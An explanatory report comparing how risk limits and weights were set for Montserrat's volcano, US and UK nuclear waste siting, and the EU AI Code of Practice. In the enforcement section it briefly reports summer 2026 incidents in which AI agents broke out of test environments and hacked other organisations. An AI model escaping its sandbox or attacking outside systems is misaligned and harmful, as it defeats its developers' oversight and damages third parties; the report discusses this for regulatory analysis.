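| 3 | 619 | 1 in 5,000 | Low |
| 2 | 2,248 | 1 in 120,000 | Minimal |
| 1 (furthest north) | 1,088 | 1 in 200,000 | Minimal |

Labelling a risk "low" adds a judgement to the number. The risk in area 3 is "low" on the medical scale, although it is twice the maximum that HSE would let a nuclear station impose on any member of the public. There may be good reasons for the difference, because no company profits from a volcano and leaving home to avoid one is a serious hardship.

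The panel also compared four options for where people might live. With the population where it was, the chance of at least one death in the next six months was between 9 and 13 per cent. Moving the 134 people out of area 4 would cut it to half a per cent or less. That move would give much less protection against the worst eruptions. The chance of 50 or more deaths would fall from between 0.3 and 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and reducing it to 0.03 per cent would require moving everyone out of area 3 as well. The figures gave officials a set of options to compare, which Fischhoff thought a decision about risk needs, but did not include what people would lose by moving.

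A standing scientific committee later took over this work and usually met every six months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) report in *Risk assessment case history* that the committee's members typically estimated the chances of 10 to 30 events over the following year. Each assessment was valid only until the next significant event at the volcano, when the committee had to update it.

Aspinall and Wadge also checked 110 of the forecasts against what happened, using the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for saving lives, 83 per cent beat an uninformed baseline. This is good evidence that the panel knew something about the volcano, and no one yet has similar evidence for forecasts of AI catastrophes. But the baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether the weights helped, since the panel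 might have done as well with equal weights.

### Equal weights and consensus

Equal weighting gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n. It needs no calibration questions, and nobody has to tell a senior colleague that their opinion will get zero weight. The usual objection is that many experts judge uncertainty badly. Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

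Pooling alone corrects much of this overconfidence. When overconfident experts disagree, their combined range is wider than any one expert's, and so more likely to contain the truth. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports results for each of the same 33 studies, and the equally weighted pool scored above 0.05 on calibration in all but one.

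In other methods, the experts try to reach agreement. The best known is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Williams (2020) compares with the classical model in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. In SHELF, experts first make private estimates and then discuss their reasons with a facilitator. Finally, they agree on one probability distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the discussion.

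Discussion can bring out things a formula would miss, such as a measurement only one person has seen, but it also lets a confident speaker sway the group. Aspinall cites a 1999 review that concluded interactive methods seemed to do worse than simple averages. The review predates the Sheffield framework, so it counts more against interactive methods in general than against that framework. An ordinary committee is probably worse than either a formula or structured discussion because, as *Quantifying scientific uncertainty from expert judgement elicitation* observes, uncertainty is often not on its agenda.

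### Testing whether the weights help

Early comparisons were biased in favour of the classical model. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers scored the pooled estimates with the model's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on this test in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. A fairer test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

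Robert Clemen was the first to try this, leaving out one question at a time, recalculating the weights and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then to 40 and found no significant advantage.

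Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8, another puts it at 0.2, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their pooled estimate is 0.5. If one tail is removed from the record, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as good as the other. The pooled chance of tails then drops to 0.32, and this is the forecast tested against the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, the bias makes the pooled forecast look about a hundred times less likely to be right than it was. The objection is sound and weakens Clemen's result, but it doesn't turn that result into evidence for performance weighting.

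Justin Eggstaff and co-authors avoided much of the problem by testing every possible way of dividing the calibration questions. Performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies, and its median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. For the 33 newer studies, Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

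The performance-weighted pool had 3.4 times the combined score of the equally weighted pool on the questions that set the weights, but 1.4 times on new questions. On the new questions, its calibration score was about 75 per cent of the equally weighted pool's, and it came out ahead only because it was twice as informative. The combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, so it counts this trade as an improvement. A regulator who mainly fears that the true risk lies above the top of the stated range might well disagree.

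Asking experts for ranges instead of single best guesses improves forecasts even without performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts. Pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, improved on a simple combination of their medians by 46 per cent. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the benefit came from asking for ranges and pooling them. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, also cautions against averaging best guesses, because a few experts' guesses are so extreme that the average may never stabilise, however many people the organisers ask.

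On balance, the evidence favours performance weighting where good calibration questions exist, though less strongly than early results suggested. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research in its favour. Colson and Cooke left Montserrat out of their 33 studies because the same experts served on many of its panels, so most of the evidence for weighting there comes from other fields.

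### Who decided where people could live

Calibration questions can measure experts' accuracy because they have true answers. Whether a family should abandon its farm to avoid a 1-in-5,000 risk of death has no true answer, so nobody can be scored on it. A seismologist with ten times a colleague's weight has earned more influence over the estimated chance of a collapse, but not over what risk the family should bear.

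On Montserrat the scientists advised, and British officials and the island's own government decided. *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999) describes several decisions in which this division mattered. In 1996 and early 1997 the authorities used a detailed map of small zones, whose boundaries balanced safety against keeping homes and businesses open. In May and June 1997 the observatory warned of a serious risk at the airport, which might have as little as 90 seconds' notice of a catastrophic flow. The authorities kept the airport open, and observatory staff watched the volcano from there. On 25 June a flow stopped within 100 metres of the airport, after everyone had got out. The same eruption killed 19 people inside the zone that the authorities had told everyone to leave.

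That August a wider poll of experts led to a warning about the risks of staying in the town of Salem. By then the authorities had replaced the small zones with three large ones. Britain's Chief Medical Officer and Chief Scientific Adviser urged everyone, especially children and people with asthma, to leave the central zone because of the ash. Officials told residents about the danger and let them choose whether to leave. Clay and colleagues connect this policy to the slow pace of building homes in the north, where many evacuees were living in crowded shelters. A resident who stayed may have accepted the risk mainly because the alternative was so bad, and the government could have improved it.

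Aspinall and Wadge found that later access decisions were mostly consistent with the assessed risk. But they could link few, if any, of those decisions to specific advice, because officials never formally explained their reasons to the committee. After nearly 20 years of eruption and an unusually long series of risk estimates, Montserrat still had no criterion for how much volcanic risk was tolerable, and Aspinall and Wadge knew of none anywhere else.

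## How aims and stakeholder views were weighted in plans for nuclear waste

On Montserrat, scientists recorded their estimates of the risk, but officials did not record how they weighed it against lost homes and farms. The US Department of Energy recorded both its estimates and its weighing in 1986, when it was looking for a place to bury the country's most radioactive waste. A 1982 Act required it to nominate at least five sites and recommend three to the president for "characterization", a detailed study that involves sinking shafts to the depth of the planned repository. The department expected each study to cost more than $500 million (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986). *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987), written by two of the decision analysts who worked on the choice, later put the figure as high as $1 billion.

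Three of the five sites were in salt: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash. Hanford in Washington state, where the government had long made plutonium for weapons, sits on basalt. The department first compared the sites in 1984 by combining simple rankings. After many people commented on those methods, it switched to multi-attribute decision analysis.

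### Attributes and value functions

The analysts took the department's aims from its official siting guidelines and turned them into 16 attributes. Two measure how much radioactive material escapes after the repository closes, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the next 90,000. The other 14 cover the roughly 80 years of building, filling and sealing the repository. Eight count deaths, separately for workers and the public, for radiation and other causes, and for the repository and the transport of waste to it. Three measure damage to scenery, historic places and wildlife, one measures disruption to nearby communities, and two measure cost.

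Deaths can be counted and costs measured in dollars, but community disruption has no natural unit, so the analysts had to build a scale from 0 to 4. Level 0 means 2,000 newcomers spread over a region of 100,000 people. Level 4 means 10,000 newcomers arrive in an area with only 10,000 residents, and the project takes much of the local water.

Six panels of specialists estimated each site's level on every attribute. Four senior managers in the department's waste office made the value judgements. Neither group saw the other's numbers until the analysts combined them, so a manager could not easily adjust a judgement to favour a particular site.

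The managers first agreed on value functions, which convert the levels of an attribute into numbers showing how good or bad they are. They rated the five levels of community disruption, numbered 0 to 4, at 0, 8, 20, 60 and 100, so going from level 2 to level 3 counted as five times as bad as going from level 0 to level 1. They chose linear functions for deaths and dollars, so the tenth death counted as much as the first.

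### How the managers set the trade-offs

Keeney obtained the trade-offs by asking the managers to compare imaginary outcomes. They thought 30 cancer deaths among repository workers were worse than 10 among transport workers. When Keeney lowered the first number to 5, they preferred the repository deaths. They were indifferent when both numbers were 10, so the analysis counts the two kinds of death equally.

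For transport accidents, the managers judged 10 workers' deaths to be as bad as 2.5 deaths among the public. They were also willing to spend another $500 million on the repository to spare a community the worst level of disruption. The final list valued a worker's death at $1 million and a death among the public at $4 million.

The four managers worked in pairs for three to four hours and then together for about four more. In the joint session, each gave a personal answer before any discussion. The analysts wanted a set of values that all four found reasonable as a starting point. Keeney did not press them to agree on everything, and the analysts left the remaining disagreements for later tests.

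### The additive formula and its conditions

The usual way to combine the attributes is to add them up:

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, vᵢ is the value function for that attribute, and wᵢ is its swing weight. The weights add up to 1. The department used an equivalent version in which every term is a cost in millions of dollars:

Total burden = K₁C₁(x₁) + K₂C₂(x₂) + … + KₙCₙ(xₙ)

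Cᵢ is the number of deaths, an amount in millions of dollars, or a percentage of the worst level on a constructed scale. Kᵢ is the price the managers put on one unit of Cᵢ. At Richton Dome, for example, the specialists expected 5.3 members of the public to die in transport accidents. At $4 million each, these deaths add $21.2 million to the burden. Community disruption there is level 2, which the managers rated at 20 per cent of the worst case. At $5 million per percentage point, the disruption adds $100 million.

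The results for the 14 attributes that apply before closure were as follows.

| Site | Deaths ($m) | Environment and community ($m) | Repository and transport costs ($m) | Total burden ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
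| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

The period after closure hardly affected the ranking of the sites. Hanford had the highest expected releases, but even these were only 0.2 per cent of the federal limit over 10,000 years.

Adding attributes up makes sense only if the amount of one attribute that someone would give up for another does not depend on the levels of the rest, a condition called preferential independence. Keeney checked this by repeating the question about workers' deaths with the repository costing $8 billion and then $18 billion. The managers gave the same answer. The condition would have failed if they had cared more about saving workers at a site that also endangered the public.

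When the outcomes are uncertain, the formula requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Suppose one site has an even chance of killing nobody or killing both 10 workers and 10 members of the public. Another site is certain to kill 10 people, with an even chance that they are all workers or all members of the public. The formula treats the sites as equally bad because each kind of death is equally likely at both, but someone who particularly dreads a large disaster would choose the second.

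The managers considered an even chance of 20 public deaths or none to be as bad as 10 deaths for certain, so they were not averse to risk in the number of deaths. That attitude is easier to defend for road accidents than for an engineered pandemic, so an analysis of AI risks could not simply adopt it.

### Why weights need ranges

In the department's version, an attribute's swing weight is the price of one unit times the number of units between the best and worst levels, divided by the total of these products for all attributes. A wider range therefore increases the weight, as does a higher price. The analysts let the repository's cost vary by $15 billion. They let public deaths in transport accidents vary from 0 to 20, a range worth $80 million at $4 million per death.

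When the weights are calculated this way, the two cost attributes have 95 per cent of the total before closure, and all eight kinds of death together have less than 2 per cent. The difference is this large because the ranges ran to billions of dollars for cost and a couple of hundred people for deaths. It does not mean that the managers thought money about fifty times as important as lives.

If Keeney had asked the managers how important lives and money were, without giving any ranges, they might have answered "equally". A 50-50 split over the same ranges would have implied a value of $54 million per worker's death. If the analysts had then narrowed the cost range to the $5.45 billion between their central estimates, the same split would have implied $16 million, even though the managers' opinion had not changed.

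Weights for different periods can mislead in the same way. The analysts also combined a score for the years before closure with a score for the years after it. On their scales, weighting the two scores equally would mean accepting 3.8 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Counting deaths in both periods equally requires a weight of 21 per cent for the later period. The U.S. Department of Energy warned in its analysis that such weights do not show importance without the ranges they apply to.

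The department's siting guidelines nevertheless ranked the aims by importance alone. They gave safety after closure "primary significance" and put cost among the least important considerations. Neither instruction determines how much weight an aim should get, because an aim can be very important and still not help anyone choose between five sites that all achieve it.

### Testing the ranking

The analysts ran a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see whether the result changed. They multiplied the price they put on a death by 5 and then by 25, doubled the price of community disruption, assumed risk aversion about deaths, and raised or lowered every site's construction costs by 35 per cent. The ranking of the five sites stayed the same each time.

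The ranking of sites was less stable under pessimistic assumptions about what might go wrong underground. Hanford still came last, but Yucca Mountain lost first place if deaths after the repository closed counted at least as much as deaths before, and it dropped out of the top three if the later deaths counted about twice as much.

The analysts could also remove whole groups of attributes. The argument came to centre on the result of removing costs, which reduced the sites' burdens to between $142 million and $300 million and moved Hanford from last place to first, just ahead of Yucca Mountain.

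### Why the department chose the site ranked last

On 28 May 1986 the energy secretary, John Herrington, announced that the president had approved three sites: Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), a report in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, says the department dropped its candidates for a second repository at the same time. In the newsletter's view, this endangered the whole programme.

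*Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1986) gives the official reasons. The department argued that costs had determined the ranking even though the guidelines made them one of the least important considerations. The cost estimates were also preliminary, and they counted a dollar spent decades later the same as a dollar spent today. The immediate decision was only about which sites to study, and studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying the others. The law also called for different types of rock where practicable, in case sites in one type shared a defect, and Hanford was the only site in basalt.

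The argument about rock types is the best of these. The formula scored each site separately, so it could not account for the possibility that two salt sites might fail for the same reason, a limit the analysts had stated in advance. But the argument supports only Hanford's place on the list and does not explain the other choices. If the department had taken the highest-ranked site in each type of rock, it would have chosen Richton Dome over Deaf Smith County, whose burden was $640 million higher. The department preferred Deaf Smith County because it did well under more combinations of aims.

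The argument about cost is weaker, because an aim of low importance still has some weight and uncertain estimates can be tested across a range. When the analysts tested the cost estimates, Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County were still better than Hanford even if construction cost 35 per cent more than expected at those three sites and no more than expected at Hanford. The department's point about spending in the distant future was fair, but it was a reason to revise the estimate rather than ignore cost.

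Leaving costs out also made the ranking depend heavily on the price put on a death. The department called Hanford's first place without costs "a telling factor", but the specialists expected about 72 deaths there, mostly from mining accidents, compared with about 40 at Yucca Mountain. Hanford came first because it would do little harm to scenery and communities, and because the managers had priced a worker's death at $1 million. If every death were priced a third higher, Yucca Mountain would overtake Hanford. At a little over twice the price, Hanford would be fourth, and at five times the price, which the analysts used in their own tests, it would be last by a very small margin.

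Anyone can check this arithmetic because the department published the estimates, the prices and its reasons for departing from the ranking. A reader in Washington state could find the step that moved Hanford up the list and dispute it. If the department had only announced that it had weighed all the relevant factors, critics could have done little more than say they did not believe it.

The National Academy of Sciences, whose experts reviewed the method, thought its main use was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". By that standard the analysis succeeded, but it did not make the decision a good one. Keeney then analysed combinations of sites, which the department had not done formally, and concluded that studying sites one after another would save the equivalent of more than $1 billion. In December 1987 Congress ended the comparison by ordering the department to study only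 Yucca Mountain.

### How Britain's committee did it

Britain had tried for three decades to find a permanent site for its own nuclear waste. Local protests stopped several plans, and in 1997 the government rejected a proposed underground laboratory at Sellafield, the country's main nuclear site. In 2003 it appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again and recommend a method of managing the waste that would "inspire public confidence". The committee left the choice of a site for later.

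CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee compared 14 options for seven kinds of waste, using 11 main criteria divided into 27 narrower ones. In December 2005, specialists from industry, regulators, environmental groups and elsewhere built the scoring scales and scored the options at a series of workshops. Fewer campaigners took part than the committee had hoped, especially in the workshop on safety, and CoRWM conceded that the scores might therefore show more agreement than existed.

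The committee's own members set the swing weights in public, with help from the decision analyst Larry Phillips. They had already collected views from four citizens' panels, a national forum of stakeholders, meetings near nuclear sites, pupils from 15 schools, and several thousand people who worked through a discussion guide in groups.

The groups using the discussion guide ranked the environment first among the criteria, but it came sixth in CoRWM's weighting. CoRWM described its weights as largely consistent with many of the views it had received. The two rankings are hard to compare because the groups ranked the criteria by general importance, while CoRWM also considered how much the options differed on each criterion. A low weight for the environment could mean that CoRWM's members cared less about it, or that they expected similar damage from every option.

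The committee also tested weights that it thought reflected the outer limits of environmental groups' views. The table gives both sets of weights for high-level waste, the most radioactive kind.

| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Environmental groups' limiting case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
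| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity, such as noise and views | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and the local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With the committee's weights, burying the waste deep underground scored higher than storing it. Phased disposal, in which the repository stays open for a long time before being sealed, scored highest, and sealing it early came a close second. Storage would have come first only if flexibility had made up about 35 per cent of the total weight.

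The committee also lowered some disposal scores in the environmental groups' limiting case, to reflect the fear that a leaking repository would itself burden later generations. Disposal with early sealing still came first, but only just ahead of local underground stores, and phased disposal fell behind some storage options. For uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel, small changes in the weights were enough to put storage first.

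The committee doubted that anyone could keep a store safe for more than 300 years, so it compared all the options over that period only. These results therefore left out the main fear about a repository, which is that it will leak much later. Specialists assessed long-term safety separately. The committee also removed cost from the weighting, because the estimates were very uncertain and differed less between options than expected. It then tested the highest cost estimates for disposal against the lowest for storage, and disposal still did better.

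### Checking the formula against an overall judgement

As well as using the formula, CoRWM's members met separately in Edinburgh to consider each option as a whole and indicate which they preferred for each kind of waste. They had already discussed ethics, the lifetime of stores and the safety of repositories over thousands of years. Members then compared their preferences with the scores and looked for the reasons for any differences.

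Most members preferred deep disposal for most of the waste, which matched the formula's ranking. Comparing the two was more useful where they differed. Phased disposal ranked first because the specialists thought an open repository gives future generations more choice. But most members doubted that anyone would ever bring the waste back up, and if they were right, early sealing should have scored higher overall. Some also thought that leaving the repository open would burden later generations for little benefit. Others did not want to set aside the public groups' preference for phasing.

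This kind of check can reveal an assumption hidden in a total score, but it can also let people return to the option they already preferred. CoRWM reduced that danger by publishing both assessments and explaining the differences. In the dispute over phasing, members broadly favoured sealing the repository early but could not agree on whether to recommend it formally.

The final report, in July 2006, recommended deep disposal, with secure storage during the decades needed to build a repository and as a fallback if the plan failed. Communities would volunteer to take part and could withdraw up to a set point. One member was fundamentally concerned that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated the long-term safety of disposal, and most of the environmental groups consulted opposed it as the final destination for the waste. The Royal Society's *CoRWM* (2006), a response to the draft, welcomed the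 choice of disposal but asked for a more detailed scientific rationale.

In October the government accepted the advice to proceed in stages, according to IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental managers. In *Nuclear risk management on stage*, analysts who worked on the scoring describe the recommendations as "remarkably well-received". Their involvement means they are not neutral, but even grudging acceptance was an achievement after thirty years of failed plans.

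### Whose values counted

In the American case, four officials set the values and their own department made the recommendation. States, Native American tribes and the public had some influence over the list of aims because they had commented on the siting guidelines. But nobody asked people in Nevada or Texas how much disruption they would accept to save the federal government $500 million. The officials answered for them, which is close to what Fischhoff had warned experts not to do.

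CoRWM consulted far more widely, but its members, rather than the public groups, still set the weights. They also decided how to reconcile thousands of sometimes conflicting answers. They had to do this in public, which was an advantage over the American managers' approach. But they had the specialists' scores beforehand, so a member could guess which weights would favour a particular option, a temptation against which the American managers were better protected.

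An AI developer that asked its own executives to weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers would be following the American approach. Even if it published every number, it could still leave out the values of the people most exposed to the risk.

### Three objections

Critics often complain of false precision. CoRWM reported weights to a tenth of a per cent, and the American analysts reported total burdens to the nearest million dollars even though the cost of building at Yucca Mountain alone was uncertain by $2.6 billion in either direction. Defenders usually reply that the totals should be read with the sensitivity tests, and that a ranking can be reliable even when the totals are not. A general rise in mining costs, for example, might affect all five sites without changing their order. This is a good answer for errors that the options share, but it doesn't address factors the analysts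 never thought to vary.

The second objection is that whoever chooses the criteria influences the result. The American attributes included deaths but not nonfatal illnesses and injuries. The analysts replied that these would largely rise and fall with deaths, so giving deaths a much higher weight would show their effect. They did that, and the ranking stayed the same. But this method works only when the omitted concern is similar to something already on the list. It can't account for a tribe's objection to any waste under its ancestral land, because no weight on scenery or historic buildings can represent that objection.

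Averaging can also hide a conflict. Suppose two groups are choosing between a sealed repository, a store and phased disposal, and care only about relieving future generations of the burden and keeping options open. The sealed repository scores 100 on the first aim and 0 on the second, the store scores 0 and 100, and phased disposal scores 55 on both. One group gives the first aim a weight of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent, and the other group reverses these weights.

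Both groups then score phased disposal at 55. The first scores the sealed repository at 80 and the store at 20, and the second does the reverse. With the average weights, 50 and 50, phased disposal wins with 55 against 50 for each of the others, although it is neither group's first choice. It may well be a sensible compromise, but an official who saw only the averages would think the three options nearly equal and would be surprised by the protests against whichever one the government built.

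### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a critic of Britain's nuclear policy, developed multicriteria mapping in the late 1990s to deal with the last two objections. He and Sue Mayer first tried it on genetically modified oilseed rape, interviewing 12 people with very different views on the crop. Each person started from a common list of options and could add more. Each also chose their own criteria, so a campaigner and an industry scientist did not have to judge the options by the same list.

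The interviewees scored every option twice on each criterion, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, and explained the difference. They then set their own weights for the criteria. The same additive formula as before produced a range for each option instead of a single total. Interviewees who thought an option was wrong in principle could rule it out, which amounted to setting a minimum requirement.

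The researchers keep each person's results separate and place them side by side. An option that does fairly well on everyone's chart is a promising compromise. If an option comes first for some people and last for others, the researchers can see whether those people used different weights, scores or criteria. CoRWM's limiting cases allowed some of this comparison, but the committee built those cases itself from what each sector had told it.

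Mapping has drawbacks. Twelve carefully chosen people are not a representative sample of the public, and whoever chooses them gains some of the power that would otherwise belong to whoever chose the criteria. Mapping also gives a minister no single ranking to follow. Stirling considers this a strength, because the minister then has to choose openly between the perspectives and cannot attribute the choice to a formula. A government that must decide by a fixed date may find it less welcome.

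## What the European code of practice requires of AI developers

The European Union lets the developers of the most capable AI models set their own limits on risk, but expects them to justify those limits in writing to a regulator. Under the AI Act of 2024, companies whose models carry "systemic risk" have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model carries it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

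Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's rules on systemic risk are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. The experts leading the work assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

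*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another developer, xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

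### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, request a recall, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk.

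The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission says it has only requested information so far. Research is exempt from the Act, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers what a model does during testing.

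The Code reaches further, at least on paper, because its signatories agree not to continue developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable, even if they never sell it. But the Code may not require a full risk assessment until a company is about to release the model. During development, the company may rely on lighter tests, at points it chooses and justifies, unless the results or an incident make further assessment necessary.

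### How a company sets its criteria

Measure 4.1 of the Code covers deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Every company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, such as threats to privacy or the environment.

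For each of the four risks, the company defines "tiers" based on what a model can do, though it may add estimates of risk or measures of how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the company has to plan for a more capable model before it has one to sell. For a risk outside the four, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. For discrimination, for instance, a limit on differences in error rates between ethnic groups might work better.

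A model can reach a tier and still pose an acceptable risk. The company must describe in advance the safeguards each tier requires and justify its claim that they keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests miss some of its abilities, or attackers get around the safeguards.

Suppose a company's cyber tier begins when a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of simulated attacks, and a new model completes 50 per cent. If better tools have raised such scores by up to 15 points in the past, the company might add 15 points and treat the model as having reached the tier. A company that added only 5 points would conclude that the model had not reached it. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. Both companies also measure their margins in test points, and neither can tell from the test how many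 more successful real-world attacks those points represent.

Measure 4.2 allows a company to go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as delaying the release, restricting access or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must do the same if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, though the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company can then release the model without using independent testers or publishing a summary of its risk report. This approach judges marginal risk, and the baseline may be a model that went on sale before the Code existed. That earlier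 model may never have gone through a formal decision on whether its risks were acceptable, though the company can't use it as the baseline if there are reasonable grounds to think they are unacceptable.

### Who sets the limit

Unlike HSE's scheme for nuclear stations, the Code sets no numerical limit on the probability or severity of harm. The company writes the criteria and decides whether its own model meets them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing use. Such checks would help establish how large the risk is, but a company could report every result honestly and still have chosen a limit that most Europeans would reject.

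There is a reasonable case for leaving companies some freedom, since they know their models best and a test that was hard in 2025 may be easy now. But a limit on harm goes out of date more slowly than a test. A regulator could set a maximum probability for an event that kills a thousand people and let each company choose how to show that it meets the limit. HSE found that a regulator can set such a number even while experts dispute the estimates.

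The Code is also unclear about how a model's benefits should count. Measure 4.1 does not include them in what a company must consider, although the Code's preamble encourages safeguards that preserve useful biomedical abilities. If Fischhoff was right that people accept risks only as part of an option, a company cannot sensibly judge whether a model's risk is acceptable without considering what the model is good for. The company will probably weigh the benefits anyway, but the Code does not require it to show how.

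### Adding up unlike risks

The company must judge each risk separately and then the model's overall risk, but the Code has no rule for combining the separate risks. Because each risk must be acceptable on its own, a low cyber risk can't offset a high biological risk. The separate limits work like the minimum requirements in a multi-attribute analysis, and the overall judgement can only add a further reason to find the model's risk unacceptable.

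The easiest approach is to accept the overall risk whenever each separate risk is acceptable. Suppose a company allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year from each of the four main risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe per year is about 1 in 250, which someone who would accept 1 in 1,000 might well refuse. The total also depends on how the company divides up the risks. If it split cyberattacks into attacks on hospitals and attacks on power grids, and gave each its own 1-in-1,000 limit, the total it allowed would rise to about 1 in 200 without any change to the model.

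The four risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since one trick for getting past a model's filters could get it to help with both weapons and cyberattacks. In the extreme case, a single failure causes all four catastrophes. The chance of at least one is then only 1 in 1,000, but the chance of all four is also 1 in 1,000, rather than the one in a trillion it would be if the risks were independent. The Code tells companies to consider whether one risk could set off others, but they can't work this out from four separate ratings.

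Adding up the probabilities also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. To avoid that, a company could assign a monetary value to each harm, as the US energy department did with deaths and community disruption. But the Code lets a company express one estimate as "moderate" and another as a range of probabilities and damage in euros, and nobody can add "moderate" to a 2 per cent chance of €5 billion in damage. Even if all four estimates were numerical, somebody would have to decide how much damage is as bad as a death and whether a manipulated election can be given a monetary value.

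Multi-attribute analysis would reveal disagreement about this, but the Code doesn't require a company to collect anyone's swing weights. Even with those weights, the company would need an upper limit or a minimum requirement from each group, because the weights show which option a group prefers but not whether even the best option is too dangerous.

### Where experts and the public could come in

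Structured expert elicitation fits most easily into Measure 3.4, which requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. A company can currently present its estimate as a one-word rating, but its methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. If the AI Office decided that an expert panel with calibration questions was state of the art, companies might need to use one or explain why not, even if the Code itself didn't change.

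Measure 3.1 suggests several optional ways to gather background information about a risk, including expert panels, as well as lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, particularly on how models affect vulnerable groups. The methods involving the public are for collecting facts about a model's effects, whereas CoRWM also wanted to know what mattered to people when it consulted them about nuclear waste. A company could hold a community consultation under Measure 3.1 without asking anyone how much risk they would accept.

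Under Measure 1.1, a company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The forecast may be a probability distribution and may draw on surveys or on estimates made with other companies. These forecasts could later serve as calibration questions, though Calleo's warning about related questions would apply. The AI Office could also ask for a second opinion from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

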